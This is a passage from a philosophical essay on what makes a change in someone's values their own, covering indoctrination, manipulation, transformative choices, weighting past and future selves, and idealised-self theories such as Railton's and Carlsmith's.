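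Yaffe contrasts this with coercion. An armed robber gives a bank employee a new reason to open the safe and relies on her to respond to it as anyone would. Koresh instead changes which facts the woman treats as reasons and what she takes them to be reasons for. Yaffe says that victims of indoctrination generally have as much of a rationale for their choices as before, so looking for gaps in their reasoning is a poor way to identify them.

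Raimondi also describes a brother and sister who live under a dictator and have both absorbed the cult of the leader. Someone gives them a pamphlet about his crimes. The brother skims it and throws it away. The sister reads it closely and with interest, but takes it as further proof of his greatness. If we judged people by their willingness to look at the other side, we would rate her fairly highly.

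The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy distinguishes responsiveness to reasons from responsiveness to reasoning, which is the ability to work out what follows from one's own beliefs and desires and adjust one's motives to match. This distinction helps explain what is wrong with the sister's response. She may be very responsive to reasoning, since her conclusion follows if she already believes that only great men attract such hatred. But she has no way to count the facts in the pamphlet against the leader.

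But Yaffe's description also fits Marta. She used to give a deer's pain no weight, and now she treats it as a reason not to shoot. Acquiring a value probably always involves treating some new facts as reasons, so this can't be what makes indoctrination objectionable. Yaffe accepts that ordinary experience changes how people respond to reasons. To separate the cases, he compares Koresh's convert with a woman called Unlucky, who makes decisions by reading tea leaves and gives Koresh money because the leaves tell her to trust him. Unlucky could lose her faith in tea leaves next week, but Koresh watches his convert and steers her back whenever she starts to drift.

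This makes resistance to change, rather than the change itself, the mark of indoctrination, which seems right. But as with Sally's psychologists, it is doubtful that anyone needs to stand by to correct her. Raimondi argues that the same defective way of handling reasons can develop in echo chambers without anyone planning it.

Still, the leader's supervision makes it harder to test whether Paul's value is responsive to reasons. After a month at his sister's house, he might begin to have doubts that never occur to him at the commune. Fischer and Ravizza tell us to hold the mechanism fixed, but without an account of what makes two mechanisms the same, it is unclear whether the other members' constant reassurance is part of it. The doubts would at least be good evidence that Paul can still respond to reasons, and that he keeps his present value partly because of the people around him.

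### Manipulation by good reasons

Testing people's reasoning would be a good way to detect manipulation if manipulation always damaged it, but Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators can also work through good reasons. On what Gorin describes as the dominant view, if there is one, people manipulate others only if they intentionally bypass or subvert their rational capacities. Gorin grants that this is true of many cases.

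Suppose Marta's colleague doesn't care about deer and wants to take over her hunting lease. He worked out that an argument about animal pain was the most likely way to get her to give it up, and he would have used a horoscope if he had thought that would work better. But everything he told her was true and relevant, and she thought it over as carefully as before.

Marta now passes all three questions: reasons brought about her change, she would revise her new value in the light of other reasons, and her general judgment is intact. Like Ernie if he found out about Diana, she might resent being used and still care about deer. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a later paper, defines manipulation by the manipulator's grounds for choosing a means of influence. If that is right, whether the colleague manipulated her depends only on him, and his having done so would not show that anything went wrong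 in her.

The case is harder if he also knew about the starving deer and kept quiet. Marta's reasoning was still sound, and she would still change her mind if she read the biologist's figures. Raimondi distinguishes such control over information from indoctrination because it relies on the victim responding to reasons in the ordinary way. But Marta's openness to the missing evidence helps her only if she comes across it. A value can be fully responsive to reasons and still exist only because someone withheld some of them. It seems best to say that the change was Marta's own but badly informed, because she can correct it with the abilities she already has. That would be less convincing if he had gone on controlling everything she read for years.

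### Changing without an argument

So far the examples of good changes have involved argument, but arguments probably account for only a small share of the changes people welcome. In *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, Kelters (2022) proposes a requirement called rationalisability, which concerns how the change came about but doesn't demand an argument. An influence meets it if it presents or represents a reason for the change and that content produces the change.

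In one example, Annie and Bernard each give a tenth of their income to charity and think, for the same reasons, that they should give a fifth. Annie starts giving a fifth after watching accurate news reports about the people her money would help, which tell her nothing new but arouse her sympathy. Bernard starts giving a fifth after listening to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" Kelters thinks Bernard's method is somewhat worse, even if it works equally well and lasts as long. The difference can't lie in what justifies their beliefs, because they hold the same beliefs on the same grounds. It lies in the fact that only the news reports were relevant to giving more.

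Kelters also distinguishes being responsive to reasons from being a "reason-responder", someone whose actions actually are responses to reasons. A drug might give a woman a compulsion without showing her any reason for it, even if she would still respond properly to any reasons she encountered. In Kelters's most extreme example, a cosmic ray strikes the brain of a girl who is indifferent to slavery and leaves her disposed to help a runaway slave. We may be glad of the result and still think something was missing from the way it came about.

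This is a claim about better and worse ways of influencing people, and Kelters allows other considerations to outweigh it, as when empty rhetoric is the only thing that will save an addict. A claim about ownership doesn't follow directly from it. Bernard already believed he should give more and went looking for something to get him to do it, so his new generosity seems to be his own, much as the smoker's freedom from cigarettes is her own after she hires a hypnotist. The chant would matter more if he had wandered past with no views about charity and come away devoted to it, because reasons would then have played no part at any stage.

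Kelters's requirement is most useful for changes that come through emotion. In 2015, photographs of Aylan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who had drowned in the Mediterranean, changed how many Europeans responded to refugees. Most of them already knew that children were dying at sea. The pictures gave them little new information but showed them the thing that mattered. If reasons can change values only through new beliefs, we would have to class this change with the one caused by the cosmic ray, which would be absurd.

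Not every emotional influence has this connection to reasons. Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him by pretending to enjoy it. They pick up his feigned enthusiasm and start to value the work, without treating his opinion as a reason. Daniel also began with a friend's enthusiasm, but it was sincere, and it led him to listen until he could hear for himself what his friend liked. If Tom's friends had gone on to discover what is enjoyable about painting carefully, their liking for it might have become their own in the same way.

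Love is a harder test because people don't seem to want it to be very responsive to reasons. A mother may go on loving her son after he turns out to be cruel, and most people would think less of her if a list of his faults could talk her out of it. So she seems to do as badly as Paul on the question of whether she would revise her value. But if she sees clearly what her son has done, warns others about him and loves him anyway, she is receptive to the reasons against him and hardly reacts by loving him less. If she can only keep loving him by insisting that his victims are lying, she is more like Paul. This fits Fischer and Ravizza's idea that recognising reasons matters more than acting on them, although they would still require some situation in which she reacted. A few attachments may be a person's own without meeting even that requirement. Alternatively, a mother's love may react to reasons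 in how she expresses it, as when she stops lending her son money.

Grief often brings insight and numbness together. Suppose a man loses interest in his career after his wife dies. Her death may have made him realise how little time people have and how many evenings he spent at the office. He may also be so exhausted that nothing appeals to him, including the friends he now claims to value more. Only the realisation about time is a reason to care less about work. At first, probably nobody, including him, can tell which accounts for the change. If his energy returns after a year and he still thinks he used to work too much, the change is more plausibly his. If his ambition returns with his energy, grief probably suppressed the value without giving him a reason to abandon it.

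Habits can change values with even less thought. Kelters gives the example of a campaigner against abortion whose close friends hate his activism and begin to shun him. If he keeps seeing them, he can expect his activism to fade. This can happen without him finding any reason to think differently about abortion. His wish to keep his friends is a good reason to stay quiet around them, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about abortion.

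Habituation is not always like this. Snellen (2023) discusses how the philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue to a certain type of practical skill to show that virtue is intelligent even when it has become automatic. An experienced nurse, for example, may comfort frightened patients without deliberating, but notice at once when one of them would rather be left alone. Years of practice have made her better at seeing what patients need, and this is part of why she cares about it. Daniel's weeks of listening did something similar for him.

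Kelters says the requirement doesn't apply to very young children, because they can't yet connect reasons to what they are learning to care about. A child who has learned to share for praise may later notice that sharing pleases other children, and that some of them take advantage of her. She may then start to share for better reasons and with more discretion. The campaigner could do something similar. If he went back to the arguments after drifting away from the cause and found that they no longer convinced him, his new outlook would be his own from then on, even though his friends' coldness first caused the change.

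## Can you approve a change of values before you undergo it?

Unlike the campaigner who drifted away from his cause, some people decide to change their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about. Giang would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects his outlook to move towards hers if they spend more time together. If he tries this and it works, it is hard to think of a change of values that would be more clearly his own, since he wanted it, chose the means and knew roughly what he would be like at the end.

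Approval in advance also has the advantage that, unlike approval afterwards, it can't be produced by the change itself. Elsa's cult could make her glad of her conversion, but it couldn't have influenced what she wanted before they met. Most large changes are less like Giang's, though, because people often don't know what their new life will be like and sometimes dread becoming the person they will later be glad to be.

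### Choosing to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this difficulty famous. In *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they are immortal, fast and strong. Your friends and family have all become vampires and tell you it is fabulous. But they are judging as vampires, and you have no idea what it is like to be one.

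Paul's realistic example is having a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting durian. She calls it personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Becoming a parent is often both, and going to war or moving to a new country may be too.

Paul argues that people can't choose such experiences rationally in the way that standard decision theory recommends. Under that theory, a woman deciding whether to have a child would assign each possible outcome a number, called a utility, for how much she values it. She would then weight each utility by how likely the outcome is and pick the action with the highest total. Paul thinks that for a personal choice like this one, the utility depends mainly on what living that life would be like for her. She would normally find out by imagining it, but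 someone who has never been a parent lacks the experience she would need to do so. Surveys of other parents report averages, which may not fit her. Even if they did, Paul thinks a woman who simply followed them would not be choosing authentically, because she wouldn't grasp what she was choosing.

Suppose the woman could somehow fill in the missing number. She may care more about her career than about family life now, but more about family life once she has a child. Decision theory doesn't specify which of these preferences she should use.

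Many philosophers think Paul overstates how little people can know. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that you can learn how good an experience would be for you without learning what it is like, for instance from other people's testimony. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary events as for transformative ones. Bykvist and Stefánsson object that only a "texture fetishist" would let the feel of a life largely determine its value. A woman may want a child because she thinks raising children is worthwhile, however it feels.

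Reuter and Messerli show how other considerations can settle the choice. Suppose a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent to money, and 25 per cent to what parenthood would be like. Her partner does want a child, and money favours neither option, so its weight is split equally between them. Having a child then scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, however unpleasant she would find it. Staying childless scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. She can therefore rank the two options without knowing what parenthood is like, provided that parenthood won't change how much each consideration matters to her. Reuter and Messerli found that parents and people without children gave fairly similar weights, which suggests that this condition may hold for parenthood, but the finding doesn't extend to other changes, such as joining a cult.

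Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. The woman can ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of guessing whether she would enjoy it. Critics have noticed that this is in tension with Paul's view that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcomes, because nobody has to imagine parenthood to want to find out about it.

Curiosity about what a change of values would be like is also a weak kind of approval. A curious woman might join Elsa's cult to discover what its members hear in jazz. She would have approved of making the discovery, but not of whatever values the cult left her with.

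Paul's argument is about rational choice, however, and people can make irrational choices that are entirely their own. If she is right, all new parents chose without fully knowing what parenthood would be like, but their love for their children could still be their own.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a similar difficulty earlier. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she suggests that decision theory applies only to middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her idea of a small decision with a shopper who faces a row of identical boxes of corn flakes and just picks one, because there is no point in deliberating. Someone making a big decision has plenty to deliberate about, but her choice may change the standards she is using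 to decide.

Ullmann-Margalit uses the word "opting" for choices that people know will transform them and that they can't reverse. They remain aware of the life they turned down. *Opting*, written in the mid-1980s, already contrasts this with converting and drifting. A convert like Saul on the road to Damascus hardly chooses. Someone who drifts makes only small, everyday choices, and may realise years later that they have added up to a different life.

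Approval in advance therefore can't be necessary for a change to be your own, unless very few changes are your own. Neither the man who lost interest in football nor the widower who concluded that he had worked too much chose to change. Advance approval might still be sufficient, or at least count strongly in favour of a change. But we need to know what someone should do when her present and future values disagree.

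### Averaging over your selves

Pettigrew proposes that people settle such disagreements much as a group would. He treats a person as a series of selves whose values sometimes differ. The present self decides on behalf of all of them. For each option, she takes the utility that each past, present and future self gives it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. If she doesn't know what a future self would value, she can assign probabilities, as she would with any other uncertainty. For example, she might give herself a 70 per cent chance of loving parenthood and a 30 per cent chance of hating it.

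Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child. Not adopting scores 7 with her now, and would go on scoring 7 if she stayed childless. Adopting scores only 4 with her now, but would score 9 with the parent she would become. To keep the sum short, leave out her past selves and call her present self's weight w, so that her later self's weight is 1 − w. Adopting then scores:

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

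This is greater than 7 if w is less than 0.4. If she gives both selves equal weight, adopting scores 6.5 and she should stay childless. If she gives her present self 30 per cent of the weight, adopting scores 7.5 and she should adopt, even though she would rather not.

Pettigrew finds few rules for how much weight people should give their different selves, past and future, and thinks those few are closer to moral rules than to rational ones. He argues that people needn't weight all their selves equally, because someone who did might feel alienated from her own decisions. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) adds that a person has some obligation to give every self at least a little weight, and perhaps more to a past self whose sacrifices benefited her. She may give less to a future self whose values seem alien, and she can ignore any self whose values she finds morally abhorrent.

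Now suppose that she is deciding whether to join a cult instead. Staying out scores 7 throughout. Joining scores 1 with her now, because the idea repels her, but would score 10 with the devoted member she would become. The sum for joining is:

w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

This is greater than 7 if w is less than one third. A woman who gives her present self 30 per cent of the weight should therefore join the cult, for the same reason that she should adopt the child. If the cult could make her so fervent that membership scored 100, she should join unless her present self had at least about 94 per cent of the weight. Restricting every self to a scale from 0 to 10 would rule out a score of 100, but she should still join at any weight below one third.

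She could avoid this result by giving the cult member no weight. But the values of a cult that only venerates jazz are not morally abhorrent, and though they may be alien to her, a parent's may be too. The average takes no account of how a future self came to exist, so she would have to decide separately that selves produced by drugs and coercion don't count. That seems sensible, but it relies on a prior view about which changes are corrupt, which the average can't supply. Pettigrew set out to explain how to choose prudently, not which values are one's own, so this is no objection to him. It does mean that a favourable average is not the kind of approval that makes a change authentic.

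It can also be unclear whether there is a new self to count. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always been proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda is also an atheist until she sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. She returns to it every day and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed, whereas Bill still has his old ones and fear is stopping him from acting on them.

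A priest might reply that fear finally made Bill take the question seriously. A month earlier, Brenda would have been as dismayed as Bill by the thought of calling for a priest. So if the usual view of her is right, disapproving of a change in advance doesn't show that the change isn't your own.

### Approving before and after

One might require that a person approve of the change both before and after it. Pettigrew tests this with a case in which someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120, so she values both lives highly and slightly prefers the first. If she adopts, her values will change, and she will value her life as a parent at only 12 and the childless life at 8. She would favour adopting both before and after, yet it looks like a bad choice, because she would end up with a life she values very little. If her present values get three quarters of the weight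 and her later values one quarter, adopting scores 99, while staying childless scores 120 because her values would not change.

This shows that approval at both times is a poor guide to what is good for someone, but less clearly a poor guide to whether her values are her own. She chose parenthood, and her disappointment may be her own judgment about how it turned out. The problem with requiring approval at both times as a criterion of ownership is a different one, that it excludes Brenda, the officer who dreaded becoming a pacifist, and every happy parent who didn't want children.

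Requiring approval only afterwards is too lenient. Thaler and Sunstein popularised "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad. The government passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, but it hardly respected his autonomy.

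Pettigrew later suggests that a nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted averages favour it both before and after. In his example, someone values staying childless at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 38 and the nudge counts as legitimate. This verdict is hard to accept if the nudge consists of subliminal messages. But he also notes that we can ask people whether they would be glad to have been nudged, as well as whether they would be glad of the result. Someone who wants to be the author of her own life may say no to being nudged even if she likes where it led. So approval can make a change someone's own only if it covers the means as well as the new value.

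The earlier paper also raises problems for autonomy that Pettigrew doesn't claim to solve. He asks when you have to endorse your values, if endorsing them is what makes you autonomous. A contented addict is autonomous if it is enough to endorse your values while you have them, but if you have to endorse them beforehand, the reluctant parent who now adores her child is not autonomous. It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. Suppose someone installs an app that will log him out of social media after five minutes, because he knows that once online he will want to stay for thirty. He is exercising self-control if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self, his earlier self has taken away his later self's options.

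The stakes are higher when the new values will last. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can make a binding promise now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He expects that by the time he retires, he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The older Fernando might have good reasons for changing his mind that the younger one hasn't heard yet, so the younger one's disapproval shouldn't always be enough to rule out his later values.

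### Working towards a value you only partly grasp

Agnes Callard describes a way of approving a change of values in advance without fully knowing the new value. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains that she uses "aspiration" for the rational process of working to care about something new when you only partly understand what is good about it. He illustrates this with two of her characters, music students whom he calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants only a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to understand music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music, though she can't quite say what she hopes to get from music. She forces herself through symphonies and promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, which a music lover wouldn't need to do.

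Callard asks what reason Jane has for listening. If Jane cited the value of music, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. If she cited her grade, she would make herself sound like Brad. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason that reflects both what appeals to her now and the person she is trying to become. Callard's earlier chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) adds that people who act on such reasons know their appreciation is defective and feel the need to improve it.

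Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and overcoming a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed more to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed. He also points out that reasons often combine. A good athlete wants to win but also wants opponents who might beat her, and nobody thinks she needs a special two-sided reason. Finally, he notes that people rarely understand their goals completely. Jane can at least say that people she respects love music and that she would like to know why.

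Katsafanas is probably right that ordinary reasons can explain what Jane does. But in his own story about running, someone still guides a change in himself, and that guidance is what matters to whether the change is his own. Jane approves of learning from the music what is good about it. She can approve of this while most symphonic music still bores her, and she doesn't have to predict or endorse the exact tastes she will end up with.

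This also helps with cults, because an aspirant approves of a particular route to a value, and it is sometimes possible to check afterwards whether she took it. Suppose a new member of Elsa's cult is as sincere as Jane. She suspects there is something wonderful in jazz and makes herself listen for hours. Then the drugs take effect, and she adores whatever is playing, even the static between radio stations. She has the enthusiasm she wanted, but she hoped to get it by hearing what is good in jazz, and she can't tell a fine solo from static. Jane would presumably refuse a pill that did the same to her.

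Aspiring to a value doesn't make it a good one. Chuck, who hurt animals until he stopped feeling guilty, may also have been an aspirant, modeling himself on a cruel person he admired. A change can also be your own without aspiration, as when falling in love or losing a parent changes what you value. And aspiration requires some idea of what you are aiming for. Katsafanas observes that Callard's examples all involve values that other people already hold, so the aspirant has someone to imitate.

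### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann, who devised the cases of Daniel and Elsa, draws on Callard for her criterion. She calls a change of values legitimate to the extent that the person determines the process for herself and can correct its course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. She judges the process, whatever value results, and offers the criterion as a starting point rather than a complete account. It considerably eases L. A. Paul's problem, because you don't need to know how a change will turn out before you begin if you can stop or redirect it when you don't like how it is going.

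But some good changes don't allow for turning back. Someone crossing a rickety rope bridge may be safer if she can't stop in the middle. New parents can't call off parenthood because the first month was awful, and if they could, some would leave before they came to love their children. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. If a button would instantly make everyone in the world peaceful, she would count pressing it as illegitimate unless the process somehow let people back out. But she thinks we would risk much worse outcomes if we gave up on legitimacy.

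That is a good reason for caution about which changes to bring about in other people, but it doesn't show that an irreversible change can't be someone's own. A mother can't undo having a child, but she can still think about whether it was a mistake, and some mothers decide it was. Suppose Elsa could walk out of her cult at any time, but the cult has spent months weakening her wish to leave. If course-correction means only having a way out, Elsa has more of it than the mother. It is more important that the person can still judge the change while it is happening, even if she can't do anything about it.

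Some changes in values happen too quickly to judge while they are under way. The woman who asks a surgeon to help her care less about being thin might wake up with a new outlook, and so might the smoker who hires a hypnotist. Neither can steer the process once it starts, but the changes still seem to be their own, because both knew fairly well what they were asking for and could have said no. Someone who becomes a vampire can't stop halfway either, and she doesn't know what she is asking for. So it seems that the less someone knows about the values she will end up with, the more it matters that she can reconsider along the way.

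### One small step at a time

Being able to turn back helps only someone who might want to turn back. Suppose Lena goes to a dinner at a commune in January because the people seem kind. She spends a weekend there in March, moves in during May, quits her job in August, and hands over her savings in October. By December she no longer answers her sister's calls. Nobody drugs or threatens her, and she thinks about each step for a week before taking it. The thought of living like this would have horrified her in January.

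Lena can consent to every step of a change without ever consenting to the whole. Suppose her devotion is rated from 0 to 10, and she is always willing to become one point more devoted, but never two. She would refuse to go from 0 to 10 all at once, but ten separate agreements would take her there. If she were equally willing to become one point less devoted, ten more agreements could take her back. Her consent to each step is therefore compatible with her ending up almost anywhere on the scale.

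Agreeing to the parts of something can amount to agreeing to the whole. A man who takes out ten loans on clear terms has agreed to owe the total, since he could have added them up at any stage and reached the same answer. Lena could have added up her steps too, but by October she would have judged the total by standards that the earlier steps had changed.

But many good lives develop in the same way. Two people meet for coffee, and twenty years later they care about each other's families and can't imagine living apart. Neither agreed to that over the first coffee, and one might have left if someone had predicted it. So how much Lena changed between January and December doesn't by itself show that something went wrong.

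What Lena knew about the direction of the changes matters more. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of joining the police. She already values conformity a little more than directing her own life, and she expects to become more conformist because she knows that officers tend to adopt the values of the job. If she joins, she will have knowingly accepted that general change, even though nobody will ask her to approve each small adjustment. Lena thought carefully about every step but had no idea where the steps led. If the commune's leader did know, and kept quiet because she would have refused to come to dinner, her agreement to the dinner does very little to make the later changes hers.

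People can protect themselves to some extent by planning ahead. In January, Lena might have asked her sister to come and fetch her for a few weeks if she ever stopped answering the phone. But it would be a mistake to let her January self forbid the change altogether. Pettigrew similarly objects to theories that require people to stick to their earlier plans, since these would seem to rule out ever acting on a new preference. A few weeks with her sister would at least let Lena look at the whole year at once and consider her old objections. If she then decided to go back, she would be approving of the whole change for the first time, though partly on the basis of values it had given her.

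## Would a better-informed version of you settle the question?

Suppose Lena spends those weeks with her sister and still doesn't know what to make of her year at the commune. Neither the Lena of January nor the Lena of December seems a fair judge of it. She might imagine a third Lena, who knows everything the other two know and much more, and reasons without mistakes. On this proposal, the change was growth if the third Lena would approve of it, and corruption if she wouldn't.

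Corruption here means damage to Lena's values, as measured by a standard that is supposed to be her own. Whether the change was her own is a separate question. Even so, the proposal would give Lena a judge the commune hasn't influenced, and she could ask this judge about the commune's methods as well as the result.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Philosophers have mostly used idealised selves to explain what is good for a person. In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and reasons perfectly about means to ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus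 wants for himself, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, but might well want Lonnie to look for some.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) similarly defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. One of the five questions he lists about this definition is which conditions are ideal.

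Lonnie's case is easy because his underlying goal, to feel better, stays the same and he is only wrong about how to achieve it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers a traveller called David who is about to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment, and asks whether David's idealised self would send him to the festival. If we can't tell without first knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, the answer depends on his present attitudes. If we can tell only because he would love music once he was fully informed, Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, any reason to go. This last doubt seems too strong, since it was plausibly good for Daniel to go to more jazz concerts even though he dozed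 through his first.

Connie Rosati raises a similar doubt about the adviser's authority. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work, an adviser must have empathy to fully understand how it feels to have a tactless friend. A tactless person without empathy may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could appreciate every life a person might lead. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to keep. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

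Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that a theory could ask the adviser to know only what the person is capable of knowing. This is a sensible change for most people, but it helps little with converts. Paul, the hunter who joined a commune, dismisses anything that counts against his leader, so an adviser who knew only what Paul could take in might be as devoted as he is.

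When a person's values change, it is also unclear which version of them to idealise. The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author summarise the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be a different idealised self for each time. With the same added knowledge, the Lena of January might be appalled by the commune and the Lena of December grateful for it. The post suggests a parliament in which versions of the person from different times, developed along different paths, vote and bargain. That would produce a decision, but the versions that grew out of the commune would presumably want seats, and somebody has to decide which versions get them, much as somebody had to choose the weights for Pettigrew's averages.

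### Fred's better self

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea to humanity as a whole, as a way of choosing a goal for a very powerful AI. He asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B.

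In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it to protect other people, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and so doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants.

The box example corrects a factual mistake, whereas the murder example resolves a conflict between Fred's desires. Most people will like how it is resolved, but the resolution relies on Fred's wish to be a different kind of person, and converts have such wishes too. If Elsa longed to be rid of her last doubts about jazz, the same method might remove them.

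### What the idealisation has to leave out

Joe Carlsmith argues that an idealised self can't provide an authoritative standard of value, although he started out quite sympathetic to the idea. The theory he examines holds that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would have certain attitudes towards it after being idealised in some way.

He compares people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could give Clippy more knowledge and check that its goal stayed the same, but they wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it valued, because they could read the goal. People have no such place in their heads. They have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a settled set of values. So it's no use requiring that the process leave your values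 unchanged, since on this theory your values are whatever the process produces. The theory's supporters can't require it to arrive at the correct values either, because they deny that any exist independently of it.

But we clearly have to exclude some processes. With enough brainwashing or rewiring, someone could turn you into a person who wants above all to eat bricks. So to say what your idealised self would approve of, we first need to know which processes would improve you and which would corrupt you, and that is the distinction we were supposed to draw by appealing to the idealised self.

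Railton accepts that giving someone full information may disturb the interests we are trying to measure, much as asking people about their preferences can alter them, and he says we need a theory of such disturbances. This leads to the same difficulty, because we would have to determine which of Lonnie-Plus's new desires reveal what is good for Lonnie and which are side effects of making him so well informed.

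### The novel that makes people egoists

Corrupting processes are harder to exclude when they don't involve drugs, violence or lies. Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to you. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Should your idealised self read it?

Suppose we must decide whether an altruist reads a novel that would make her an egoist. If she reads it, she will think it helped her see the truth, and if she doesn't, she will think she was lucky to avoid it. We can't ask her which view is right, because we don't know what she is like until we have made that decision.

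Perhaps she could learn what is in the novel from a summary, without being changed by it. But Carlsmith also describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, and is still inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If Denny vividly imagined what saving those lives meant, he would want to donate the money. Many people would say that imagining this improves his judgment. If it does, we need a reason to let it influence his idealised self while not letting the novel influence yours, and "the novel makes people selfish" isn't a neutral reason.

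Another of his examples is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to think that being in it is the best thing in life, because it rewards their brains so strongly. But travel, good food and romantic love also work partly by rewarding the brain. The machine might cause an addiction that people endorse, or it might show them how good an experience can be.

### Methods that could teach you anything

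Carlsmith considers a test that would help with some of these cases. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. If an orator or a pattern of flashing pixels could convince you of anything, the content has very little to do with why you agree. Elsa's drugs do badly on this test because they would have made her adore whatever was playing. Daniel's weeks of listening do better, since they might have led him to love bluegrass if he had listened to that instead, but probably not the hum of a refrigerator.

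Carlsmith's counterexample is love of one's home town. Most people who love the town they grew up in would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and the same goes for families. Few would conclude from this that they had been brainwashed. The smoker who hires a hypnotist is similar, because the hypnotist could perhaps have used the same technique to put her off cheese.

The test also misses some of the most important cases. The novel turns people into egoists because of its content, and a different text of the same length wouldn't, so the novel passes. A message perfectly fitted to one false or harmful conclusion would pass too.

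The test's importance is also harder to explain if no values are correct independently of the idealisation. For factual beliefs, a method that can make you believe anything is unreliable because your belief won't depend on the truth. Supporters of the idealised self can't give that explanation for values. They could say that such methods ignore the person's own capacities for judgment, but then their explanation would rest on the older idea of bypassing. It seems best to treat the test as a reason to look more closely at how someone changed. Someone who loves her home town can usually say what she likes about it, and she can notice if it changes for the worse.

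### Choosing a procedure without asking the person

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealisation procedure. We might find one that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, or we might choose one using either the person's actual attitudes or their idealised attitudes.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, because if you knew everything, you couldn't make a mistake out of ignorance. But if you can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts you have now, it is unclear why you could with all the facts. Your fully informed self would still have to settle the conflicts among your desires.

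A better-informed version of you would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become an alien. Few people would decide whether to put a dog down by asking what the dog would want if it became a god, and it isn't obvious why people should treat their own case differently.

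We could also require the better-informed version of you to be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative, but each requirement needs a defence, such as a reason to trust what you want when calm over what you want when passionate. Philosophers often recommend adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, but that still leaves open how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In science, simplicity is often a good guide to the truth, but if there is no independent truth about values, that gives us no reason to prefer simple ones.

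### The same books in a different order

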